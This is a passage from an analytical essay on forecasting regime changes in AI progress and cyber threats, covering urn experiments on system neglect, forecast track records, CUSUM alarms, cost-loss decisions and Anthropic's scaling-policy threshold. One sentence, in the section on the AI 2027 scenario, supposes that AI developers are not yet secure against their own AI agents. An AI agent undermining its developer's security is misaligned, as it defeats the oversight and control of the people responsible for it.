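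People should therefore be more prone to overreact in stable, noisy settings, where changes are rare and signals are unreliable, and more prone to underreact in unstable settings with precise signals. This prediction is relative, so it would still hold if people underreacted everywhere, as long as they did so least in the stable, noisy settings.

The idea extends a 1992 finding by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Most people find 4 heads in 5 flips more convincing evidence of a heads bias than 32 heads in 60. But the first result favours a heads bias by about 13 to 1, and the second by about 30 to 1, because the odds depend on how many more heads than tails there were, which is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second.

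### Forty students, twelve settings

For their first study, Massey and Wu recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago by advertising a "probability estimation task", so that most would be comfortable with numbers. The typical participant had taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics. The twelve settings paired each base rate (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) with each diagnosticity (1.5, 3 or 9). Urns had a 60–40 mix of colours at a diagnosticity of 1.5 and a 90–10 mix at 9.

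Each participant watched 18 sequences of ten balls and, after every ball, estimated the chance of a switch. The screen showed the base rate and the contents of both urns throughout. Participants could win or lose up to 10 cents on each estimate, depending on its accuracy, under a rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe, provided they don't mind small risks. They earned $11.62 on average, while perfect use of Bayes' rule would have earned $14.23.

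The main measure was how far participants raised their estimate after a blue ball. The correct median revision was 0.056 in the most stable, noisy setting and 0.231 in the most unstable, precise one. The participants' median revisions were only 0.022 and 0.116. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, by the largest margin in the most unstable, precise one, as the hypothesis predicts.

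These medians support system neglect less strongly than they first appear to. The absolute difference between the participants' revisions in the two settings was about half what it should have been, but in relative terms their revisions grew about fivefold, while the correct ones grew only about fourfold.

Massey and Wu's fitted model is better evidence, because it estimates which base rate and diagnosticity would make the participants' answers correct. By those estimates, participants treated a 2% base rate as if it were 3.4%, and a 20% one as if it were 10%. They treated a diagnosticity of 1.5 as about 2.1, and one of 9 as about 5.6. They therefore responded to a tenfold difference in base rates as if it were about threefold, and to a sixfold difference in diagnosticity as if it were less than threefold.

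How much people underreact overall depends on whether the average is a mean or a median. Using means, the 2003 chapter found overreaction in six settings and underreaction in the other six. The differences between settings followed the prediction with both averages, so this pattern is more reliable than any claim that people are generally too slow or too quick to see change.

### Ruling out random error

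Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because nearly all mistakes will be too low when the correct answer is 97% and too high when it is 3%. In their second study, with 32 students, Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences whose correct final answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%, which left room for mistakes in both directions.

For instance, three red balls followed by three blue ones look very much like a switch. With a base rate of 5% and a diagnosticity of 1.5, the correct probability of a switch is 41%. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red looks much less like one, but with a base rate of 15% and a diagnosticity of 4, the correct probability is again about 41%. Participants overestimated the chance of a switch mostly when the sequence looked like one but the base rate and diagnosticity were low, and underestimated it mostly in the reverse case. This pattern held in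 most comparisons for 29 of the 32 students. Random error alone would have made participants equally accurate in both cases.

In the third study, fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of estimating probabilities, and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for Bayes' rule, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

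A player should first predict blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the most stable, noisy setting, participants did so when the chance of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most unstable, precise setting, they waited until it was 90%. The 90% figure exaggerates their caution, because a single blue ball in that setting can raise the probability from about 20% to about 70%, so even a perfect player would seldom change their prediction near 50%. Such jumps don't explain the 11% figure, since the probability climbs slowly in the stable, noisy setting.

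According to the fitted model, participants in this study treated all three levels of diagnosticity as roughly 3, so they reacted to a blue ball in much the same way whether it was weak or strong evidence.

Participants mostly underreacted when they gave probabilities and overreacted when they made predictions. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give probabilities start from their previous number and adjust it too little, while people who predict one of two colours can't make a small adjustment. If that is right, the same analyst might revise a written probability too slowly but change a yes-or-no verdict too quickly.

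### Practice helps only a little

Participants in the 2005 experiments faced new numbers in every sequence, so they had little chance to learn any one setting. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students that chance. Each student stayed in a single setting for 20 sequences of ten balls and was told after each sequence whether the switch had happened and when.

System neglect shrank only modestly. In 43 of 48 comparisons between pairs of settings, Li and colleagues found greater underreaction where signals were more precise or changes more frequent. The same was true in 40 of 48 comparisons for the last four sequences. Relative to perfect play, 55% of the students improved their earnings, which is not clearly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most of the improvement came in settings with a diagnosticity of 9.

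Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the feedback was. They describe each student's judgments with a simple rule that adds a fixed amount to the probability after a blue ball and changes it by another fixed amount after a red one. The rule that best matches Bayes' rule adds about 5 points for a blue ball in the most stable, noisy setting and 58 in the most unstable, precise one. Students can find a good rule by trial and error only if a rule that would have worked in the last sequence also works in the next.

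In one setting with precise signals, the best rule for one sequence earned between 48 and 80 cents on the others, while in a setting with noisier signals the results ranged from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents. Students learned more where feedback was consistent, but with only twelve settings it is hard to separate the effect of consistency from that of other differences between them.

Threat forecasters get worse feedback than any of these students. They may wait years to find out whether a regime changed, and may still disagree about the answer. Long experience is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has overcome system neglect.

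### Neglect, or a pull towards the average

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2025) reports a repeat of the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner, which found stronger neglect than in 2005. Participants treated base rates of 1% and 10% as if they were 3.7% and 6.5%. They thus reduced a tenfold difference to less than twofold, and they did the same to a sixfold difference in diagnosticity. People who responded well to the base rate were no more likely than others to respond well to diagnosticity, so a forecaster who is careful about one may still neglect the other.

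Massey and Wu's explanation is that signals are in the foreground and keep changing, while the system stays in the background. A reviewer of the published version, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, pointed out that other processes could produce the same numbers. People might pull every base rate towards the experiment's average of about 5%, move their answers towards 50%, or find numerical probabilities hard to use.

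The earlier experiments address some of this. A habit of shading answers towards 50% can't explain the results of the second study, where the correct answers were already close to 50%, or the third, where nobody reported a probability. The 2025 learning experiment helps test for a pull towards the average, because each student saw only one setting and had no range of settings to average. The pattern was somewhat weaker there than in 2005, so such a pull may explain part of the original result. All of these experiments described the urns numerically, so the difficulty with numbers remains.

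People may also judge a signal by an average they formed outside the laboratory. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people start from the signal strength their experience suggests and adjust only partly for the details of the case. On that account, a forecaster used to false alarms would discount a reliable warning. Experience with mostly reliable warnings would lead to the opposite error of trusting a poor one.

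### What a break alarm is worth

The same standard applies to the detector of faster AI progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which has an average false-alarm rate of 38%. Suppose it catches 90% of real changes, and that before the alarm there was a 10% chance that the rate of progress had changed.

In 1,000 such cases, the rate would have changed in 100, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also raise 342 false alarms among the other 900 cases. Of the 432 alarms, only 90 would be real, so the chance of a real change after an alarm is about 21%.

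This detector's diagnosticity is 0.90 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.4, which is between those of the two noisier kinds of urn. A false-alarm rate of 5% would raise the diagnosticity to 18 and the answer to 67%. System neglect should cause the largest errors under these conditions, because the alarm would look the same in both cases and the false-alarm rate would probably be in an appendix.

The table shows how the answer varies with the chance of a change before the alarm and with the false-alarm rates in the simulations.

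| Chance of a change before the alarm | 14% false alarms | 38% false alarms | 54% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |

The absence of an alarm from this detector is more informative than an alarm. With a 10% chance of a change beforehand and the average false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to just under 2%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the detector catches 90% of real changes. If it caught only half, the chance would fall only to about 8%.

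Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people fail to recognise how strong two weak signs of a rare event are together. If an event has a 2% chance and a signal is nine times as likely when the event occurs as when it doesn't, one signal raises the chance to 16%, and two independent signals raise it to 62%. An analyst who considered each signal separately might dismiss both. But running the detector again next month would not provide a second independent signal, because nearly all the data would be the same.

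### From urns to forecasters

Participants in the urn experiments knew the base rate, the diagnosticity and what both regimes looked like. Technology risk forecasters have to estimate all three. Analysts disagree about the base rate even for past military revolutions.

This uncertainty can produce the same pattern as system neglect without any mistake in reasoning. Suppose a forecaster thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. For a first signal, she should apply Bayes' rule to the average, 11%, and a signal with a diagnosticity of 9 then gives a 53% chance of change. She will appear to have overreacted if the true base rate is 2%, which makes the correct answer 16%, and to have underreacted if it is 20%, which makes the correct answer 69%. Past forecasts that follow the pattern are therefore weak evidence of bias unless the forecasters could have known the base rate.

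Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that laboratory experiments in which people infer a hidden state mostly find underreaction, while surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly find overreaction. The surveys show more overreaction at longer horizons and for quantities whose movements soon fade, and more underreaction at shorter horizons and for quantities whose movements persist. The underreaction in 11 of 12 urn settings is therefore not good evidence that professional forecasters react too slowly.

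The relative pattern has better support outside the laboratory. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) tested for it in abstract experiments, a more natural experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets, and concluded that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. The market results matter because many participants have experience and money at stake. Li and colleagues also cite experiments that found system neglect in demand forecasting and pricing, where the signals are closer to those in business. However, bettors learn who won within hours and traders see new prices every day, and there is no comparable test with forecasters of rare technological threats.

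Forecasters may also prefer a particular answer, while the urn players had no reason to. Massey and Wu suggest that a traditional shopkeeper would be slower to accept a shift to online retail than someone who sells online. A security company that profits from new threats and an official responsible for the old defences might also interpret the same signal differently, even if both knew the base rate.

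The experiments are most directly useful where part of the system is known, as with a detector's published false-alarm rate. An analyst who would give the same answer whether that rate was 5% or 38% is neglecting it, whatever the true base rate is. For the unknown parts, a forecaster can at best state a range. With a base rate between 2% and 20% and a diagnosticity between 1.5 and 9, the probability of change after one signal could be anywhere from 3% to 69%. Two forecasters at opposite ends of that range would learn more from comparing their assumptions than from arguing about the signal.

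## The forecasting errors each framing invites

Forecasters who assume a gradual trend tend to keep old data and assumptions for too long, while those who assume a regime change tend to discard them too soon. Since 2022, several groups have published dated forecasts about AI and later checked them, so there are now documented examples of both mistakes. Most of these forecasts concern test scores, dates and revenue, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people forecast attacks.

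### Old data and explained-away surprises

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates what a forecaster would have predicted by extending a straight line through the best models' scores up to September 2024. The line would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and every model that raised the top score after that was a reasoning model. The researchers deliberately chose a date that was bad for the old trend, so the small error is some evidence for extrapolation.

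But the error from a slope that is too low grows the longer a forecaster uses it. A forecaster who kept using the rate from before the April 2024 break would underestimate the paper's index by 0.34 units after one year and 0.67 after two. The two-year error is almost two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Trend forecasters can usually find a reason to doubt a result above the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the institute published these forecasts.

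One reader objected that the hard section had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey question, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that combined total. The objection has some merit, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more problems about one time in 20. The question was also about the best score of any model, and when many models take such a short test, the best score probably includes some luck. But the forecasters could have allowed for that luck by predicting a higher score.

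A forecaster can find an excuse like this for almost any single result, so they should also add up the misses. Suppose six results in a row are each 0.9 standard deviations above the line. None is remarkable alone, but if the misses are independent, chance would produce a total that high only about one time in 70. Statisticians call this running total a CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, propose a reversed version, which starts from the latest results and works backwards to decide how much old data to keep.

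### Forecasters who didn't extrapolate

In spring 2026 the same panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

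The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, a little slower than METR's rate for the whole period since 2019. A doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. The experts appear to have extended an old trend after the rate had changed.

The panel's longer forecast doesn't fit that explanation. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030. Even at METR's slowest rate, growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach 8 hours by about the end of August 2027. The experts therefore expected progress to slow to well below any rate METR had measured. The median superforecaster's date, 2028, was much closer to the trend.

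Some forecasters of cyber capability seem to have made the same mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a 2025 survey was right or fairly close on four tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Based on explanations from a few dozen participants, Epoch guesses that one main reason was that people pointed to how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating the existing trend.

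These misses are therefore partly evidence against ignoring the trend, so abandoning trends would be the wrong response. But the old rate was also too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, notes that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR already put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

### One measure at a time

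A forecaster can also predict a test score fairly accurately and still be wrong about its consequences. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that participants in the 2025 survey predicted a score of 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and the best model scored 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Anyone who had treated the lower-than-expected coding score as a sign of weak demand for AI would have lowered a revenue forecast that was already much too low.

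Harm, like revenue, can depend on whether a system finishes a whole task. For example, a forecaster who extrapolated only the average number of steps completed in AISI's 32-step simulated attack would have missed the first complete attacks.

The choice of measure can also ruin an otherwise good long forecast. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines. Cotra's forecasts of company spending and computing power per dollar were close. But she assumed that better algorithms would bring gains of 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the actual figure at 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain. Cotra had said she was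 less sure of the algorithm estimate than of any other part of the model.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025, in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months.

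The figure depends a good deal on how the graders combine the predictions.

| Comparison | Actual pace as a share of the scenario's |
| --- | --- |
| Averages across categories of prediction | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the individual predictions | 84% |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph originally published | 66% |
| 80% time horizon, against the corrected trajectory | 104% |

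The group prefers the averages across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. This is reasonable, but someone who wanted to show that the scenario was on schedule could have picked the last row. The graph in the row above it contained an error that made the predicted curve too steep.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The new grading leaves out the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, which weakens the evidence of a speed-up. Those predictions included one of the clearest misses, a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% when the best was 74.5%. The group's worst prediction was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and the group wonders whether it should have chosen a better measure. It may be right, but forecasters who replace a measure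 after a miss should also keep scoring the old one.

### Dates that move with the latest models

Forecasters who expect a break may put a lot of weight on a few recent results. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published the forecast of superhuman coders behind *AI 2027*, and Lifland moved his dates later within a month. The group's dates got later still over the rest of 2025. Then Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that in three months his median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.)

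The reasons included METR's new task set, results from three new models and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had instead lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from around 25% to around 15%. Each of these revisions may be justified, since strong evidence should move a forecast, but people prone to system neglect would also make large revisions on weak evidence. If three months of results can move a median date by more than a year, a forecaster should expect later results to move it again, possibly back.

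### Capability without use, and a response that didn't come

In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese Communist Party consolidated the country's AI projects and gave high priority to acquiring computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that this had apparently not happened, adding that its members aren't experts on China. In the scenario, the leading American company's security was also good enough to stop major criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, partly because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

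The same section did better on capability. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the Epoch index suggests a gap of about four months. The forecasters were fairly close on the technology but wrong about how governments and companies would respond, much as some observers of the Gulf War saw a revolution before armies had reorganised. The error is mild, because not every step in a scenario is meant to be likely, and China could still consolidate its programme later. But a defender who had planned for a consolidated Chinese programme by mid-2026 would have planned for the wrong threat environment.

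Forecasters can also easily treat a capability as if people were already using it effectively. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI made coding four times as fast. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an earlier METR trial with tools from early 2025, developers took longer when they could use AI. The studies covered different people and tools, so the staff could still be right, but a forecast of faster AI research depends heavily on whether it uses reported or measured gains.

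The AI Futures Project made a related mistake when it graded the scenario's claims about biological weapons as on track. It cited the precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken in 2025, which are not evidence that anyone was using the models to make weapons.

### Why an outdated slope can forecast better

Even when the rate has changed, forecasters may do better for a while with the old rate. Suppose an index now grows 5 points a year faster than it used to. A forecaster who starts from the current score but keeps the old rate will be 10 points too low after two years. This error is a bias because it is always in the same direction.

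Using only the results since the break removes that bias, but with so few results the estimated slope could be well off in either direction. If its standard error (its typical distance from the true slope) is 6 points a year, the forecast is typically off by 12 points after two years, so the outdated slope does slightly better at first. Once more results have reduced the standard error to 3, the typical error after two years is 6 points and the new slope does better.

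Forecasters usually compare the two with

*mean squared error = bias² + variance*

If the new slope has a standard error of 6, it scores 12², or 144, while the old slope scores 10², or 100. If its standard error is 3, the new slope scores 6², or 36. In this simple case, the new slope is the better choice when its standard error is below the change in slope, here 5 points a year. The length of the forecast doesn't affect this threshold, because both errors grow in proportion to time.

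How soon that happens depends on how often results arrive and how noisy they are. With a result every three months and a typical scatter of 4 points, the standard error of the new slope is about 7 points per year after four results, 5 after five and 3 after seven. The new slope would therefore become more accurate than the old one after about a year, or sooner if the change in slope were larger.

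Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that, for this reason, it can be best to use some data from before a break. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* adds that the best window depends on the break's size and direction and on which parameters it affects. The window is therefore hard to choose just after a break, when forecasters know least about these things.

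The example also assumes that the forecaster starts from the current score. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, who studied forecasting after breaks, examined a similar method called intercept correction, in which the forecaster shifts the whole line by its latest error. This corrects for a jump but leaves the old slope in place after a rate change. It can also make the forecast worse if the latest error was only noise.

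The old slope looks even better when it isn't clear that anything has changed. If the chance of a break is only 10%, the old slope's mean squared error in the example is 10, or a typical error of about 3 points. The new slope's typical error is still 12 points. A forecaster who discards the base rate along with the old data would therefore make a typical error about four times as large.

### Combining forecasts and widening ranges

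Forecasters can take a simple average of the two slopes' forecasts instead of choosing one. The table shows the typical two-year error, in points, of each forecast and of the average, assuming the rate has changed and the old slope was known exactly.

| Standard error of the new slope | Old slope | New slope | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 5.8 |
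| 2 | 10 | 4 | 5.4 |

The average does best in the first two rows because it halves both the old slope's bias and the new slope's random error. The new slope alone does better in the third row, where it is precise. If a break were unlikely, the old slope alone would do better. With a standard error of 6, averaging beats the old slope only if the chance of a break is above 48%.

Forecasters who don't know when a break occurred can fit the trend from several starting dates and average the forecasts. In *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, Pesaran and Pick (2011) found that this reduces both bias and overall error compared with using a single window, except when the break is very small. Averaging gave smaller errors than some competing methods on weekly returns for 20 equity index futures. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that averaged forecasts of monthly inflation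 in 21 OECD countries were generally better than single-window forecasts. They also tried giving older data gradually less weight, but the results depended heavily on how fast the weights fell.

The method gives an average of about 2.9 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 125 days, when applied to METR's estimates from 2019, 2023 and 2024 onwards. That is close to the later estimates of about four months, though those use much of the same data. The method avoids an argument about which starting year is right.

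Averaging is less suitable when the possible outcomes are far apart and people have to prepare for them, as in the invented example of either about 100 or about 400 attacks. Defenders need to see both outcomes and their probabilities.

Forecast ranges also need to allow for a change of regime. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an average growth rate of 0.55 units a year for the whole series, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The paper's estimates for the periods before and after the break, 0.352 and 0.689, are both outside that interval. The interval is calculated for a single constant rate, so it can be narrow even if the rate changed.

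This has a large effect on long forecasts. The paper predicts a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the top is about 11 times the bottom. If the range accounted for both of the paper's estimated rates, that ratio would be about 40. The wider range would be less useful for planning, but it would reflect more accurately what a forecaster knows.

Some forecasters widen their ranges by judgement. In the August update, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project lowered his model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. He thought the model's forecast was overconfident, and he made the change partly to allow for things the model had left out.

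### Scoring both framings on the same questions

Forecasters who see a gradual trend and those who see a regime change can settle some of their disagreements by answering the same questions in advance. The Epoch index's rise from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026 allows a rough test after the fact.

| Growth rate used | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before April 2024, about 8 points a year | 159 | 8 too low |
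| Whole series, about 12 points a year | 163 | 4 too low |
| Since April 2024, about 15 points a year | 166 | 1 too low |

The forecaster who accepted the rate change did best, as the theory predicts when forecasters have more than a year of data from after a break. The test covers only one outcome, and it is a little unfair to the other two forecasters because Epoch estimated the newest rate from data up to December 2025, which includes part of the period being forecast.

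An overall score can hide which framing did well on which subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions they answered in 2022, and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Someone choosing whose AI forecasts to trust would need separate scores for the AI questions.

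A forecaster with good judgement can still make a run of errors in one direction. Suppose that each year a score will rise by 10 points under the old regime or by 20 under a new one, and she correctly gives the new regime a 20% chance. Her probability-weighted forecast is a rise of 12 points. She will look alarmist in every year without a change, when that forecast is 2 points too high, and complacent when the change comes and it is 8 points too low.

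*Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024) shows that even forecasters with perfect knowledge of the present will make predictable errors like these. In the best-known example, traders for much of the early 1970s priced the Mexican peso for future delivery below its fixed exchange rate. This looked like a persistent mistake until the peso lost almost half its value in 1976. Such errors average out only over many regime changes, and AI forecasters have seen one or two at most.

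Records also differ between capability and harm. As a rough test on harm, the table compares Google's counts of exploited software flaws for January to August 2026 with three forecasts: one that keeps the 2025 monthly number, the earlier forecast based on a constant share of disclosed flaws, and one that assumes AI has tripled the monthly number.

| Exploited flaws | Same number | Same share | Tripled number | Actual |
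| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 85 | just under 130 | 254 | 141 |
| High-risk only | 18 | 34 | 55 | 75 |

The tripling forecast was far too high for all flaws combined, but for high-risk flaws it was the closest of the three, though still too low. Nobody is known to have registered these forecasts in advance, and someone who had already seen the counts could have made either framing look more accurate by choosing which count to judge it on.

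## Choosing when to act before the question is settled

A firm finding of regime change requires a failed prediction and evidence that the change has lasted, which can take years to gather. A company deciding whether to install software fixes faster doesn't need to wait for that finding. If installing them faster costs little and a breach would be ruinous, a modest chance that the threat environment has changed justifies the faster schedule.

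### Cost and preventable loss

Suppose a protective measure costs 2, in any unit, and would prevent a loss of 40 if the regime has changed. Acting costs 2 whatever happens. Not acting costs 40 times the probability of a change, which is 1.2 on average if that probability is 3%, and 4 if it is 10%. The two options cost the same at 5%. This is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to work out when a frost warning is worth acting on. It recommends acting when

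*probability of change > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent*

Under the rule, some disagreements about probability do not affect the decision. If one forecaster puts the chance that the regime has changed at 16% and another puts it at 69%, both should still take the measure.

The loss in the formula includes only the damage that the measure would prevent. If it would prevent half the damage, the preventable loss is 20 and the threshold rises to 10%. Some measures also help under the old regime. For example, companies were probably patching too slowly even in 2025, so faster patching would have prevented some losses. If the measure saves 1 under the old regime, the threshold falls from 5% to about 2.6%. If it saves 2 or more, it is worth taking however unlikely a regime change is.

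The simple rule also assumes that the company must act now or never. Suppose instead that a review in six months will settle the question, and that a quarter of the loss, 10, would happen before then. Waiting costs nothing if the regime hasn't changed, and 12 if it has: the early loss of 10 plus the 2 spent on acting late. If the company can't recover the cost of acting, acting now is better only if the probability of a regime change exceeds 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If it could recover half that cost after a reassuring review, the threshold would be 9%.

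Irreversible harm has the opposite effect. A developer can't recall a model once thieves have published it. If the whole loss would happen before the review, waiting has no advantage and the threshold is 5% again.

The rule is least useful for the worst harms. With a cost of 2 and a preventable loss of 400,000, the threshold is 0.0005%. Nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small, and the same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster. For such harms, it is probably better to choose the precautions that reduce the risk most for their cost.

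### An alarm that adds up small surprises

Two additions turn a CUSUM, the running total of misses, into an alarm. In each period, the forecaster subtracts a fixed allowance from the excess over the trend, so that ordinary scatter doesn't build up. The total also returns to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

*new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + excess − allowance)*

The forecaster raises the alarm when the total reaches a set level. Without the reset, a long run of low results would pull the total down, and a later rise would have to offset that drop before it could trigger the alarm.

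Here are eight months of invented results, in standard deviations above the trend, with an allowance of 0.5.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excess | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Running total | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

An alarm level of 2 gives a warning in month 6, and a level of 3 gives one in month 8. No single month is more than 1.6 standard deviations above the trend, so a forecaster waiting for one month to reach 2 standard deviations would not yet have had a warning.

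A lower level gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The next table assumes that the noise is independent and normally distributed, and that a real change raises the average result by one standard deviation.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Average delay after a real change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 years | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8.4 months |

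Raising the alarm level by one adds two months of delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms. The best level depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a false alarm does 2 units of harm and each month of delay does 5, lowering the level from 4 to 2 adds about 0.5 units a year from false alarms but avoids about 20 when the regime changes. The lower level is therefore better if the chance of a change is more than about 3% a year.

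This method suits monthly counts of things like exploited software flaws better than it suits the scores of new AI models. If comparable scores come out only once a quarter, a delay of 6.4 results lasts more than a year and a half.

### Writing the criterion down first

Forecasters should choose the allowance and the alarm level, like the metric and the curve, before the results arrive. Otherwise the people who would have to pay for a response have a reason to choose a level that the results don't reach.

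The same is true of criteria written in words. A usable criterion specifies the measure, the level, how long it must last, the source of the data and the response. For example, a company might decide that if Google's count of exploited high-risk flaws averages more than 15 a month for three months, it will install fixes for such flaws within three days. (The average for January to August 2026 was 9.4.) Without the three-month condition, one large campaign could trigger the response. Without a named source, each side could cite its own count, and without an agreed response, the company would still have to debate what to do after the count passed the level.

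### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, includes a criterion for a rate change. For the criterion to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI in the research. That rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

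A doubling here means two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, normal progress is ninefold a year and doubled progress is 81-fold. Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April because readers could have thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to reach. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up of research labour would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

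The level is clear, but "aggregate capabilities" can be measured in different ways. METR had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because METR included unreleased models.

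On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

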